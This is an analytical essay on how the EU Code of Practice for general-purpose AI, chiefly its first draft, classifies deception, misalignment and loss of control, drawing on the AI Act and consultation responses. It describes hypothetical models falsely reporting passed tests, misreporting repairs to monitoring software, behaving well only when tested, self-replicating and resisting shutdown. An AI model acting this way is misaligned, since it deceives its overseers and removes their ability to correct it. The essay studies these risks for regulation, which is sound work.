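# Deception, Misalignment and Loss of Control in the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

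## The Code of Practice and the law behind it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary European Union document for companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. These models can do many different tasks, and other businesses can build them into their own products. Independent experts wrote the Code between October 2024 and July 2025 to show model makers one way to meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence that entered into force on 1 August 2024. For most models, those duties cover matters like documentation and copyright. Companies whose models are among the most capable in the world must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a large part of the Code covers how to do this.

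Some of those risks involve a person misusing the model, such as a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon. Others could start with the model itself, which might mislead the people who use or test it, pursue something they did not intend, or become impossible for them to correct. The drafters had to decide whether companies should look for this second kind of risk and what to call it, and they changed their answer more than once. The Act gave them less guidance than one might expect.

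### Which models, and which duties

Under the Act, a company that places a model on the EU market is its provider. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, applies the systemic-risk rules to a model if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. *Article 3*, as the Commission publishes it, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown, so the threshold rises as those models improve.

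A standard that changes over time is hard to apply, so the legislators added a fixed threshold. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one basic calculation on numbers with decimals, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. The threshold was meant to cover the most advanced models, which in December 2024 came from "a handful of companies", according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

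Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ a good deal in what they can do, which is probably why exceeding the compute threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can contest that presumption by showing, from the model's actual capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can amend the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve, and it can designate a model that falls below it. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the Commission added that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for such a designation. These factors are relevant to loss of control because a model that acts on its own through software tools can go wrong in more ways than one that only answers questions.

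*Article 55*, reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of these models four duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

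The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is the broadest. It covers the "sources" of those risks, and risks from a model's development as well as its release and use. It is less clear how far the duty applies before release, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A model could already cause problems inside the company at that stage.

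All four duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market in August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

### What counts as a systemic risk

Articles 51 and 55 refer in general terms to systemic risk, which Article 3(65) defines. They don't mention deception, misalignment or loss of control, but they don't mention biological weapons or cyberattacks either.

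Under that definition, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model to the products that other companies build on it, and then to their customers. Article 3(2) separately defines "risk" as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity.

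Under the Act's definition, a model's habit of telling users it has finished work it has not done is not yet a risk. The habit makes certain harms more likely, but someone still has to connect it to a harm of the right kind and size, such as false safety checks at hundreds of firms that all rely on the same model. The word "specific" in the definition is harder to apply, because weak models produce falsehoods too. One can argue that falsehoods from the strongest models are different because people find them harder to catch and give those models more important work. Whether that satisfies the definition is a matter of judgement, since the text does not settle it.

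A provider could not work out from these articles alone what to test for. The legislators left that to codes of practice. Under Article 56, the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of representatives of the member states, must aim to have codes cover the type and nature of systemic risks, "including their sources, where appropriate", and the measures for assessing and managing them. The word "taxonomy" comes from Recital 116, which uses the same terms to describe the "risk taxonomy" that codes should help to establish.

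A taxonomy here is an ordered list. The type of a risk is what could go wrong, such as a loss of control. Its nature includes features such as whether someone intends the harm. A source is something that can give rise to a systemic risk without being one itself, like the false reports in the example above. A named risk calls for its own assessment, whereas a provider considers a source only as something that might contribute to a risk. Much of the later argument about deception concerned this distinction.

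Recital 110 was the drafters' best support in the Act for the content of the list. A recital is an explanatory paragraph that comes before the articles of an EU law. It creates no duties by itself, but courts and officials use it to interpret the articles. The European Commission's *Recital 110* opens with a non-exhaustive set of systemic risks, including major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors, then describes dangers that "international approaches" have identified. These include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" or training other models. The recital also lists a model's autonomy and access to tools among the factors that influence systemic risk.

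Loss of control and misalignment therefore have a modest basis in the law. The legislators reported that international bodies thought these risks deserved attention, but did not order companies to test for them. The reference still matters because Article 56 requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it has codes drawn up.

Recital 110 gives weaker support for including deception. It covers the dissemination of false content and the facilitation of disinformation, both of which concern what reaches the public, but does not mention a model that misleads its own developers or users. The argument for including deception in the taxonomy therefore has to be indirect, through control or perhaps through "model reliability", which the recital lists among the factors that influence systemic risk.

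### Who wrote the Code, and what signing it means

The Commission chose independent experts to draft the Code and divided them into four working groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert chaired the group on transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald chaired risk identification and assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired technical risk mitigation, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired governance. The five Chairs and eight Vice-Chairs made a team of 13. The taxonomy belonged most naturally to Samwald's group, though the four groups worked closely together and all the Chairs put their names to the text.

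The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) reported nearly 430 submissions to the consultation. Nearly 1,400 participants took part in the first round of drafting, according to a Commission figure cited in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025). Providers, other businesses and campaigning groups wanted different things from the document, and the Chairs had to hear each of them.

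The drafting schedule was also tight. Article 56 required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, and the Commission could impose common rules if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025. The Chairs released the first draft on 14 November 2024 and the second in December. The third came out in March 2025 and the final Code in July. On 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply, the AI Office and the Board published their assessment of whether the Code was adequate.

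Signing the Code is voluntary. In the preamble to the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Chairs wrote that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act". By contrast, if a company follows a European harmonised standard, the law presumes that it complies with its duties to the extent that the standard covers them. Standards bodies write these technical specifications at the Commission's request, and the Code is meant to serve in the interim until they exist.

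The EU confirmed this modest status in 2026. The original Act had allowed the Commission to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the Union. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that power on the reasoning that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. The Commission still publishes an assessment of a code's adequacy. The legislators did not amend Article 55, which still refers to an "approved" code even though the approval procedure no longer exists. To address this, a recital of the new regulation states that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

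The wording of the Code still matters because the duties in Article 55 are compulsory for signatories and non-signatories alike. A provider that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission, which in practice means designing and defending its own method. The Code gives signatories a ready-made method, and the AI Office can check them against it. *Recital 117*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, accordingly describes codes as a "central tool" for compliance.

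Leaving a risk out of the Code formally changes very little. The first draft's preamble made clear that a gap in the Code would not free providers from dealing with systemic risks as they emerge. But a company with limited time and testers will probably begin with the risks the Code names, and may well stop there. The disputes over individual entries in the taxonomy therefore concerned what companies would test in practice.

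### Capability, propensity, misalignment and loss of control

A capability is something a model can do when asked, while a propensity is something it tends to do whether or not anyone wants it. A model that bluffs well when asked to play poker has shown a capability. If a model asked to run software checks regularly reports that all of them passed when some failed, even though nobody asked for a false report, it has a propensity. Both models produce false beliefs, but only the second should worry its developers much.

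Testing for a capability is fairly direct. Testers ask the model to do the task, give it any tools that might help, and try hard to get it to succeed. One convincing success shows that the model has the capability. Failure is weaker evidence, because the testers may not have found the right way to draw the ability out. The final Code requires providers to leave a safety margin for this problem, known as under-elicitation, when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

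The same method is useless for a propensity, because lying on request shows only that a model follows requests. Testers have to give the model an ordinary job in which a false report would be easy and perhaps convenient, say nothing about honesty, and keep their own record of what happened. They have to repeat this across many kinds of job to measure how often the model lies, because the rate may be near zero in one setting and high in another. They can never be sure that they have thought of the settings that matter, and if the model can tell a test from real work, good behaviour in the test may not carry over.

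The remedies differ too. A provider can respond to a dangerous capability by restricting who may use it, or by training the model to refuse certain requests. Neither measure helps much when a model misreports its work to an honest customer who made a harmless request. In that case, the provider has to change the model's tendency to misreport, or have someone check its reports.

The Chairs' plan for the first draft shows how easily rules of this kind can focus on capabilities. Their example of a proportionate rule had an "if-then" form: if a provider finds that a model has capability X, it must have mitigations Y in place. A propensity is harder to fit into that form, since a provider would have to say how often the model must misbehave, and under what conditions, before the rule applies. The final version covers both capabilities and propensities. Signatories monitor them separately once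 a model is on the market, and may use either to set the levels at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what a model pursues or does and what people intend or value. It does not require malice. The model that gave the false report on the software checks could have learned to do so because training rewarded reports of success and nobody verified them. The principles in the Chairs' first draft already distinguish intentional risks from unintentional ones, and give misalignment as the example of an unintentional risk.

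Loss of control is a possible outcome in which people can no longer reliably direct a model, change it or shut it down. Misalignment does not lead there on its own. Even a badly misaligned model poses little danger if it can do very little, because its developers can retrain it or switch it off. The danger grows when a model has both the wrong aims and the ability to act on them, for example by copying itself to computers that its developers do not run, which is the self-replication risk raised in the recital.

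Deception, which the Code did not define until its third draft, can make misalignment or loss of control harder to detect. Developers correct a model based on the behaviour they observe, and the AI Office judges a provider largely on the results of the provider's tests. If the model appears safer in those tests than it is, the developers have no reason to correct it, and the provider may report in good faith that the risk is acceptable.

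## What the first draft of November 2024 listed

The taxonomy takes up three of the 36 pages of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, under the heading "Measure 6". Companies that signed would have committed to using it as a basis for assessing and reducing systemic risk. The Chairs divided it into types of risk, their nature and their sources, as the Act suggests. They listed loss of control as a type and deception as a source. Misalignment appears in two places outside the list of risks.

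### Six risks, including loss of control

Measure 6.1 names six things that Signatories "will treat" as systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the automated use of models for AI research and development; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. Companies could add others, and the Chairs suggested some, ranging from major accidents to harm to "human agency".

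The whole entry on loss of control reads: "Issues related to the inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models." "Issues related to" is broad enough to include a near miss. "Powerful" and "autonomous" narrow the entry, but the Chairs gave no measure of either and did not specify whose control they meant. Suppose a customer loses control of a software agent for a few minutes, and it keeps deleting their files after being told to stop, but the developer can still shut the model down for everyone. A company could argue that the entry covers this case or that it doesn't.

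The entry on loss of control also names no harm, so a company would have to work out for itself how an uncontrollable model leads to damage of the kind and size that the Act's definition requires. For manipulation, the Chairs gave election interference and loss of trust in the media as examples, so a company would know roughly what it was trying to prevent.

The entry on automated research overlaps with the one on loss of control. The Chairs worried that models doing AI research could greatly speed up AI development and lead to "unpredictable developments" of the most capable models. People could plausibly lose control this way, so two of the six risks arguably reflect the same fear.

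A model on its own only produces output. It can act on the world once someone builds it into a system with tools and permissions, so an assessment of loss of control that ignored such systems would have little value. The Chairs anticipated this difficulty, and the introduction to the taxonomy committed companies that also run such systems to take them into account when assessing the model.

### Misalignment as an unintentional risk

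Measure 6.2 covers the nature of risks. The Chairs chose eight attributes that affect how a company should assess and mitigate a risk: where it originates, who drives it, whether anyone intends it, whether it has a precedent, how its probability compares with its severity, how fast it develops, how visible it is and what course it takes.

The Chairs listed misalignment under intent, where the two options are "intentional" and "unintentional (including misalignment)", as in their drafting principles. For who drives the risk, they listed states, groups, individuals and an "autonomous AI agent". Under visibility, a risk can be overt or covert. Together, these options could describe a model that secretly works against its developers, although the Chairs did not combine them themselves. A covert risk could equally be a bias that nobody notices for years.

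The draft's labels combine a little awkwardly. Misalignment counts as unintentional because nobody at the company wanted it, which makes sense for an ordinary training error. But if the agent drives the risk and conceals what it is doing, "unintentional" describes only the humans' part in the event. The Chairs did note that their examples were neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. No separate duty depended on the choice of label, since companies only had to treat these attributes as relevant.

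### Deception as a source of risk

Measure 6.3 lists sources of risk. The Chairs sorted them into the model's capabilities, its propensities, and the circumstances in which it operates, which include its access to tools, the human oversight it receives and how many people use it.

The list of dangerous capabilities includes the entry "Persuasion, manipulation, and deception". Situational awareness, which roughly means a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested, has its own entry. Self-replication, self-improvement and the ability to train other models share an entry. The remaining entries cover cyberattacks and weapons, autonomy and adaptability, and long-term planning. The Chairs added that many of these capabilities also matter for beneficial uses.

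The list of dangerous propensities begins with "Misalignment with human intent and/or values" and "Tendency to deceive", followed by bias, confabulation (making things up) and a lack of reliability and security. The next entry combines "goal-pursuing", resistance to goal modification and "power-seeking". The last is "colluding" with other AI models or systems.

The first draft lists deception twice as a source of risk, once as a capability and once as a propensity, but not as one of its six risks. Persuasion and manipulation, which it lists alongside deception as capabilities, also appear among the risks. The risk of large-scale manipulation covers someone using a model to flood an election campaign with false stories, but no listed risk directly covers a model misleading the engineers who test it. Such deception becomes relevant when somebody connects it to another risk, most obviously loss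 of control.

There is a good case for placing deception among the sources of risk, because a lie does damage through what people do when they believe it. This placement also lets deception count towards several risks at once. The drawback is that a company has to notice the connection between deception and those risks before it does anything about it.

### Undefined terms and an unfinished entry

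The Chairs defined none of these terms. Their opening statement said that terms in the Code would have the same meaning as identical terms in the AI Act, but the Act does not define deception, misalignment or loss of control. They had also adopted the principle that companies should understand as clearly as possible how to satisfy the detailed measures. The taxonomy did not yet meet that standard, and the Chairs more or less admitted it, calling the draft "light in detail" and blaming a lack of time.

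If a model reports a successful software test it never ran, this could be a tendency to deceive, a confabulation or a lack of reliability. The Chairs listed the three separately, so they presumably thought them different, but a company could not tell from the list how they differed. It also could not tell whether deception requires the model to have some internal representation of the truth, or whether one false report is enough to count. A company that wanted a less alarming label than deception could therefore have chosen either of the other two.

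The draft puts quotation marks around "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" and "colluding", but not around misalignment, the tendency to deceive or resistance to goal modification. Writers often use such marks when they want a word without all its human implications. If the Chairs meant them that way, they applied them unevenly, because deceiving someone suggests a mind at least as much as colluding does. The draft also leaves self-replication unmarked, though Recital 110 puts quotation marks around "self-replicating". These differences may just reflect several people drafting in a hurry.

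The entry on colluding ends with the words "to do so", but nothing earlier in the entry shows what "so" refers to. It probably refers to the entry just above, in which case the Chairs meant models colluding to pursue goals, resist modification or seek power. The two entries were probably one sentence that someone split, likely in haste. On that reading, two models that cooperate on a task their users gave them would not necessarily be colluding. That limit is sensible, but companies should not have to infer it from a stray phrase.

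### What a company had to do with the list

The obligations began with the Safety and Security Framework, a company's general policy for managing systemic risk. Measures 8 to 10 set out the risk assessment steps that this policy had to cover. Risks and their sources were considered at different points in the assessment.

Measure 8 required a company to determine which systemic risks were "particularly relevant" to its model. The company had to consider the six listed risks, including loss of control, and could also consider other elements of the taxonomy, such as deception. It could still accept loss of control as a systemic risk in general but conclude that it was not particularly relevant to its model.

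Measure 9.1 then required the company to identify pathways by which developing or deploying the model could produce each identified risk, and to estimate the probability of each pathway. A hypothetical pathway to loss of control could start with a developer using its own model to maintain the software that monitors other models. The model reports that a repair works when it does not, and engineers trust the report. The monitoring then misses the next serious fault, and a model with wide permissions goes on acting without anyone noticing.

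Measure 9.2 required any company that had found such a pathway to consider deception. The company had to identify and map the capabilities, propensities and other sources that might enable the pathway, and provide "systemic risk indicators" for each. The Chairs did not define an indicator, but presumably they meant a sign that the company can observe. In the example, it could be the share of repair jobs in which the model's report contradicts the log of its actions.

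Measure 9.3 required companies to sort the dangerous capabilities and propensities into tiers of severity. At least one tier had to mark the point at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. Some capabilities could be ranked by whom the model can help, from a trained chemist to a student to anyone. Ranking a tendency to deceive by how often it happens, the obvious scale, can be misleading. A model that lies once in 10,000 jobs, always about safety, may be worse than one that lies every day about trivial things. The Chairs did not propose tiers of their own, but asked whether a standard or consensus was forming and whether "severity" was the right word.

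Measure 9.4 also required companies to give their best estimates of when they would develop a model that triggered the indicators. Such forecasts work reasonably well for capabilities, which tend to grow as companies spend more on training. They are stranger for propensities, because a company would have to predict when one of its own models would start deceiving people to a worrying degree. A company that could predict this would presumably change its training to prevent it, and a company answering honestly might often have had to say that nobody knew.

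Measure 10 covered the collection of evidence. Its opening paragraph committed companies to investigate the "capabilities, propensities, and other effects" of their models, but the more detailed provisions did not mention propensities. Companies had to run "best-in-class" evaluations of a model's capabilities and limitations, and to use extra training or better prompts to draw out its full abilities. They had to test the model both in a realistic system and in one that would reveal its greatest potential for harm.

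Those are mostly instructions for testing capabilities. Two other provisions would be more help to a company that wanted to measure a tendency to deceive. One required evaluations to match the range of settings where the company planned to use the model, although the Chairs' example concerned European languages rather than honesty. The other required significant exploratory work, such as open-ended attempts by outside experts to find unforeseen problems. The Chairs' list of possible methods also included simulations and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a bad property so that they can study it. Both are useful for research on deception, but the draft left the choice of method to the company.

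### The later measures

None of Measures 11 to 22 mentions deception, misalignment or loss of control. They hardly mention the other entries in the taxonomy either, because the Chairs wrote them in general terms that would apply to any risk. Some of the measures fit deception better than others.

Measure 11 required companies to collect evidence during training, for example at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and afterwards. Training explicitly included reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results, which may teach it to report false ones. After release, companies had to repeat the relevant tests at least every six months and monitor the model in use.

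Measure 12 required matching safeguards for each indicator or tier of severity. Companies could modify the model's behaviour, place safeguards around it or give tools to others. They also had to state where no suitable safeguard existed yet. For deception, that statement might have been the most informative part of a company's framework, especially because Measure 22 would have required companies to publish their frameworks, with some redactions.

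The security provisions protected unreleased models mainly against theft, through measures such as access controls, simulated attacks and employee screening. None required a company to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere, even though the Chairs had listed self-replication as a dangerous capability. Restricting access to the model's files might help prevent both theft and self-copying, but a model that already has legitimate access to a company's computers poses a different security problem from a thief.

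Each company also had to write a report on each model, describe the conditions for halting a model's development or deleting it, and enable independent testing, especially at high tiers of severity. It had to report serious incidents and near misses to the AI Office. A model caught falsifying its test results might qualify as a near miss, but the Chairs had not yet defined a serious incident. A company that found a strong tendency to deceive would therefore have had procedures to follow but very little guidance on which results should cause concern.

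The biggest gap in the draft was that its evaluation rules did not require companies to check whether a model's situational awareness or tendency to deceive had distorted the test results, even though the Chairs listed both as dangerous.

### What came from the consultation questionnaire

In the summer of 2024, the AI Office ran a public consultation to inform the Chairs' first draft. The European Commission (2024) originally set a deadline of 10 September, which the AI Office extended to 18 September. *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), the response from the Greek digital-rights group Homo Digitalis, reproduces the questions.

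In Question 10, the AI Office asked whether its list of systemic risks was comprehensive, and said it had based the list on Recital 110 and international approaches. The list included loss of control as a risk from "model malfunctions". The description of this risk was longer than the one the Chairs later used, and much of it used the recital's wording.

The first draft contains nearly all the parts of that description, but in different places. Alignment with human intent became the propensity "Misalignment with human intent and/or values". Self-replication and the training of other models became capabilities, and access to tools was listed among the model's circumstances. Only the inability to control a model remained in the entry on loss of control. This is an inference from the wording, because the Chairs did not describe how they composed the list. Dividing the description this way would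 explain why the entry is so thin.

The inference is easier to support for some neighbouring entries. The questionnaire described cyber offence as "Risks related to offensive cyber capabilities", and the first draft uses the same words. The phrase "democratic values and human rights" appears in both the questionnaire's entry on disinformation and the draft's entry on manipulation. Automated AI research, however, had no entry in the questionnaire's list of risks.

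Question 11 listed eight sources of risk: autonomy, adaptability, access to tools, types of input and output, release strategy, the potential to remove guardrails, computing power and training data. Several of these reappear almost word for word in the draft. The eight did not include deception or misalignment, and none was a propensity. Respondents could raise deception under "Other", with 700 characters for comments.

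The AI Office's grouping of the risks probably draws on Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim report by 75 experts published that May. The report also separated malicious use from malfunctions and placed loss of control among the malfunctions. Its headings on malicious use include disinformation and manipulation of public opinion, cyber offence and "dual use science risks", all of which have close counterparts in the questionnaire.

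The interim report, however, used the heading "systemic risks" for effects on jobs, inequality between countries, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. None of these is among the six risks in the first draft, although privacy, the environment and economic stability appear among the optional additions. The interim report also noted that researchers disagree about how likely society is to lose control of AI. The entry in the Code includes no such caution, but a risk could be listed there for its severity as well as its probability.

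### The resemblance to a paper from 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is the closest match for the entries on deception, which the questionnaire cannot explain. The paper is about testing models for very large-scale harm, and it distinguishes whether a model has dangerous capabilities from whether it has the propensity to use its capabilities harmfully. Its 21 authors included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities and five behaviours that alignment tests should look for. The table sets these beside the nearest entries in the first draft.

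| Paper of 2023 | First draft of 2024 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Cyber-offensive capabilities | Little |
| Deception | "Persuasion, manipulation, and deception" | No longer a separate entry |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Same entry as deception | No longer a separate entry |
| Political strategy | None; "strategising" is closest | The political element is gone |
| Weapons acquisition | Weapon acquisition or proliferation | The draft also names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities |
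| Long-horizon planning | Long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategising | Broader |
| AI development | Self-improvement; ability to train other models | Automated research is also one of the six risks |
| Situational awareness | Situational awareness | None in the name; the draft gives no description |
| Self-proliferation | Self-replication | The paper also covers escape and earning money to buy computing power |
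| Pursuing goals that differ from those supplied | "Goal-pursuing" | The draft omits the condition that the goals differ |
| "Power-seeking" | "Power-seeking" | None; both have quotation marks |
| Resisting shutdown | Resistance to goal modification | Shutdown is gone |
| Collusion with other AI systems against human interests | "Colluding" with other AI "to do so" | The purpose is unclear |
| Resisting malicious users | None; removal of guardrails is closest | In the paper this is a desirable behaviour |
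| None in the list of behaviours | Tendency to deceive | New as a separate entry |

The overlap is probably not a coincidence. Both the paper and the draft use the phrases "situational awareness" and "long-horizon planning", and four behaviours from the paper appear together in the draft in almost the same order. Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the paper, later joined the team that wrote the Code, as a Chair and a Vice-Chair.

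The Chairs probably borrowed directly from the paper, but this is unproven. They never named it. They credited their review of existing best practices, the consultation, a workshop with providers, the Act and several international agreements, and mentioned the "evolving literature on AI Governance" without naming any of it. Many researchers used this vocabulary by late 2024, so the Chairs could have picked it up elsewhere. No author of the paper led the group on risk identification, which most likely produced the taxonomy.

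Some of the changes lost useful information. Shevlane and colleagues had specified long-term goals different from those supplied by the developer or user, whereas "goal-pursuing" on its own could describe any competent software agent doing what its user asked. It is also odd that the taxonomy includes loss of control among its risks but leaves out resistance to shutdown, which is a very direct warning sign.

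The Chairs may have followed a precedent in merging deception with persuasion and manipulation. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* describes Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini 1.0 models in four areas, one of which was "persuasion and deception". The two abilities are different, however. Shevlane and colleagues described persuasion as skill in shaping people's beliefs and getting them to act, while deception involved telling believable falsehoods, predicting how a lie would affect someone and keeping track of what to withhold. A company could test whether its model can change voters' minds, which would fall under the merged entry, and learn almost nothing about whether the model could hide a mistake from an engineer.

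The first draft also listed misalignment as one propensity among several, alongside bias and confabulation, whereas the 2023 paper equated testing a model's harmful propensities with testing its alignment. Shevlane and colleagues had deliberately excluded harm from models that perform important tasks incompetently, because they thought existing tests suited it best. The Chairs put incompetence and misalignment in one list. This is convenient for a regulator interested in all causes of harm, but it makes it harder to distinguish a model that fails at its task from one that succeeds at the wrong task.

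By listing "Tendency to deceive", the Chairs went further than the paper's lists. Shevlane and colleagues had treated a deceptive tendency mainly as a problem for testing. They warned that a model aware of its situation could deliberately behave well during an evaluation, and they wanted tests that could rule this out. They also expected alignment tests to be the hardest to build. For instance, a model that says it does not object to being shut down might act differently given a real chance to prevent it. The Chairs adopted much of the paper's list of dangers, but not its requirement to make tests robust against deception or its advice to treat the model itself as a possible threat when designing security.

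### What the consultation found

The AI Office received 427 submissions, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). According to the questionnaire, a summary based on aggregated answers would be published. The AI Office presented initial results at the opening meeting on 30 September 2024 and said publication would follow in the autumn, according to the European Commission's *kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place online* (2024). No such summary appears to have been published.

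The material that became public contains little about deception or control. CADE's *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements*, a short account by a digital-policy project, reports that the main disputes were over how much companies should disclose about their training data and whether outsiders should audit their risk measures. Model providers were more reluctant than other respondents to share information about open datasets. Audits could affect how well anyone detects a deceptive model, but CADE reported no discussion of that.

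The individual answers were not readily available either. In January 2025, Robert Gorwa of the WZB Berlin Social Science Center asked the Commission for all the responses. His published correspondence, *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*, shows that he later narrowed the request to 22 submissions from model providers and argued that respondents had already agreed to possible publication. Those 22 would be the most interesting here because they came from the companies that would have to run the tests.

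Some groups had quite different priorities. Asked whether the list of systemic risks was complete, Homo Digitalis called for more attention to the full range of fundamental rights and warned that people affected by AI would struggle to prove harm. It did not comment on loss of control. One organisation's answer does not represent all 427, and because the questionnaire did not offer deception as an option, a full count of the ticked boxes would not show how many respondents cared about it either.

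Providers had another chance to influence the text at a workshop in October. The European Commission's *First workshop with general-purpose AI model providers* says that the Chairs and Vice-Chairs would ask questions based on the providers' submissions, under Chatham House rules, which let participants repeat what was said but not who said it. Participants in the wider drafting process would receive summary minutes. There is no public evidence that any provider requested or opposed the entries on deception at this stage.

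### The questions the Chairs left open

The Chairs asked participants three questions about the taxonomy: what criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic, which risks should be prioritised for addition to the main list, and how to deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

None of these questions covered what deception or misalignment meant, or whether they belonged in the taxonomy. The question about criteria did matter for loss of control, because a criterion based on harm that has already happened would favour discrimination and disinformation, while one based on the worst possible outcome would favour loss of control. The question about additions also allowed critics to argue for putting deception, privacy or anything else on the main list. The Chairs gave participants two weeks, until noon on 28 November, to reply.

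## Objections to the first draft and the answers to them

The European Commission later reported that the survey on the first draft drew 354 submissions. The AI Office promised respondents confidentiality on the survey form, and outsiders can read very few of the submissions. ACT (2024), a trade group for app developers, is unusual in having put its completed form online, and a few other organisations published letters or blog posts. Outsiders therefore cannot count how many respondents supported or opposed an entry. The public responses are probably also a skewed sample, since a campaigning group has more reason to publish its views than a company that would have to run the tests.

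The form left little room for comments on deception. The list of sources ranged from weapons to the number of people using a model, and included both deception and misalignment. Respondents could rate the list on a four-step scale, from removing it entirely to leaving it nearly as it was, and had 500 characters, or about 80 words, to explain their rating. The questions on copyright allowed 2,000 characters.

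This may partly explain why the published responses hardly mention deception or misalignment. ALLAI (2024), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, appears to be the only respondent that publicly raised deception by a model, and it wanted the problem given more attention. Loss of control drew far more criticism. Critics with limited time probably started with the six named risks, because every company would have to consider those, and often did not get to the others.

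Some respondents had other priorities. COMMUNIA (2024), which campaigns on copyright, answered only the questions on transparency and copyright. University Paris Nanterre's *Comments by the Interdisciplinary Working Group (AI)²* (2024) discusses risk mostly in terms of biased data and acceptable error rates.

### Useful abilities on a list of dangers

Several critics thought the Chairs had listed ordinary, useful abilities as dangers. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee, part of a professional computing society, cited "Long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategising" in *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024). It pointed out that businesses routinely use machine learning to forecast demand, with little risk. It asked the Chairs to specify when such a capability becomes dangerous, and suggested that the role of a human overseer should be a key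 factor.

CDT Europe (2024), a digital-rights group in Brussels, had a similar worry about persuasion. Every political and advertising campaign aims to persuade, and the group feared that companies would suppress legitimate speech to reduce a loosely defined risk.

Neither group made this argument about deception, but it partly applies. A model that can deceive can also write a con artist's dialogue for a novel or play the fraudster in a bank's staff training. A company that removed this ability would lose something useful, and its model might still misreport its own work. A tendency to deceive has no comparable benefit, because the person who receives the false report never asked for it. The objection therefore applies to the capability entry but mostly not to the propensity entry.

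The draft already partly addressed the committee's request, since a company had to map a capability only if it might enable a pathway to a systemic risk. A tool's ability to forecast demand for umbrellas would presumably not need to be mapped. The request was still reasonable, because the Chairs had put the word "dangerous" in the heading without explaining when it applied.

The objection was stronger against the entry on automated AI research, which the Chairs had listed as a risk in its own right. The committee wanted it removed, arguing that faster AI development should not count as a harm to European science. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, made a better argument in *EU AI Act* (2024). It wrote that automated research was "not in itself a risk or even a hazard" and at best a risk factor for something else, which the Chairs' own scheme classes as a source.

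There is a better case for treating loss of control as a risk than for treating faster research as one. One could object that neither is harmful in itself, since even a model that nobody can stop hurts no one until it does something harmful. But once people have lost control, they have also lost the usual means of limiting whatever harm follows, and faster research doesn't have that effect by itself.

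In *On the EU AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, who had recently left a senior policy post at OpenAI, and Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a US research centre, defended the entry on automated research. They acknowledged that models already generate training data and write code that speeds up their developers' work, but considered these uses valuable and far short of fully autonomous research. Because the path from one to the other might be gradual, they wanted to keep the definition roughly as it was and have companies measure how much each new model added. This gives companies something to monitor but doesn't answer Hugging Face's point about classification.

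A related complaint was that a model's developer cannot know how customers will use it. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee argued that much of the draft from Measure 6 onwards depended on deployment, and asked the Chairs either to confine the Code to development and release or to bring more deployers into the working groups. This matters for loss of control because a developer can test whether its model resists correction in a simulated office, but can't know which passwords and permissions a customer will later give the model.

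The Chairs' provision for testing models as part of realistic systems partly solves this problem. Hugging Face named it among the parts of the draft it wanted to build on.

### Whether anyone can test for loss of control

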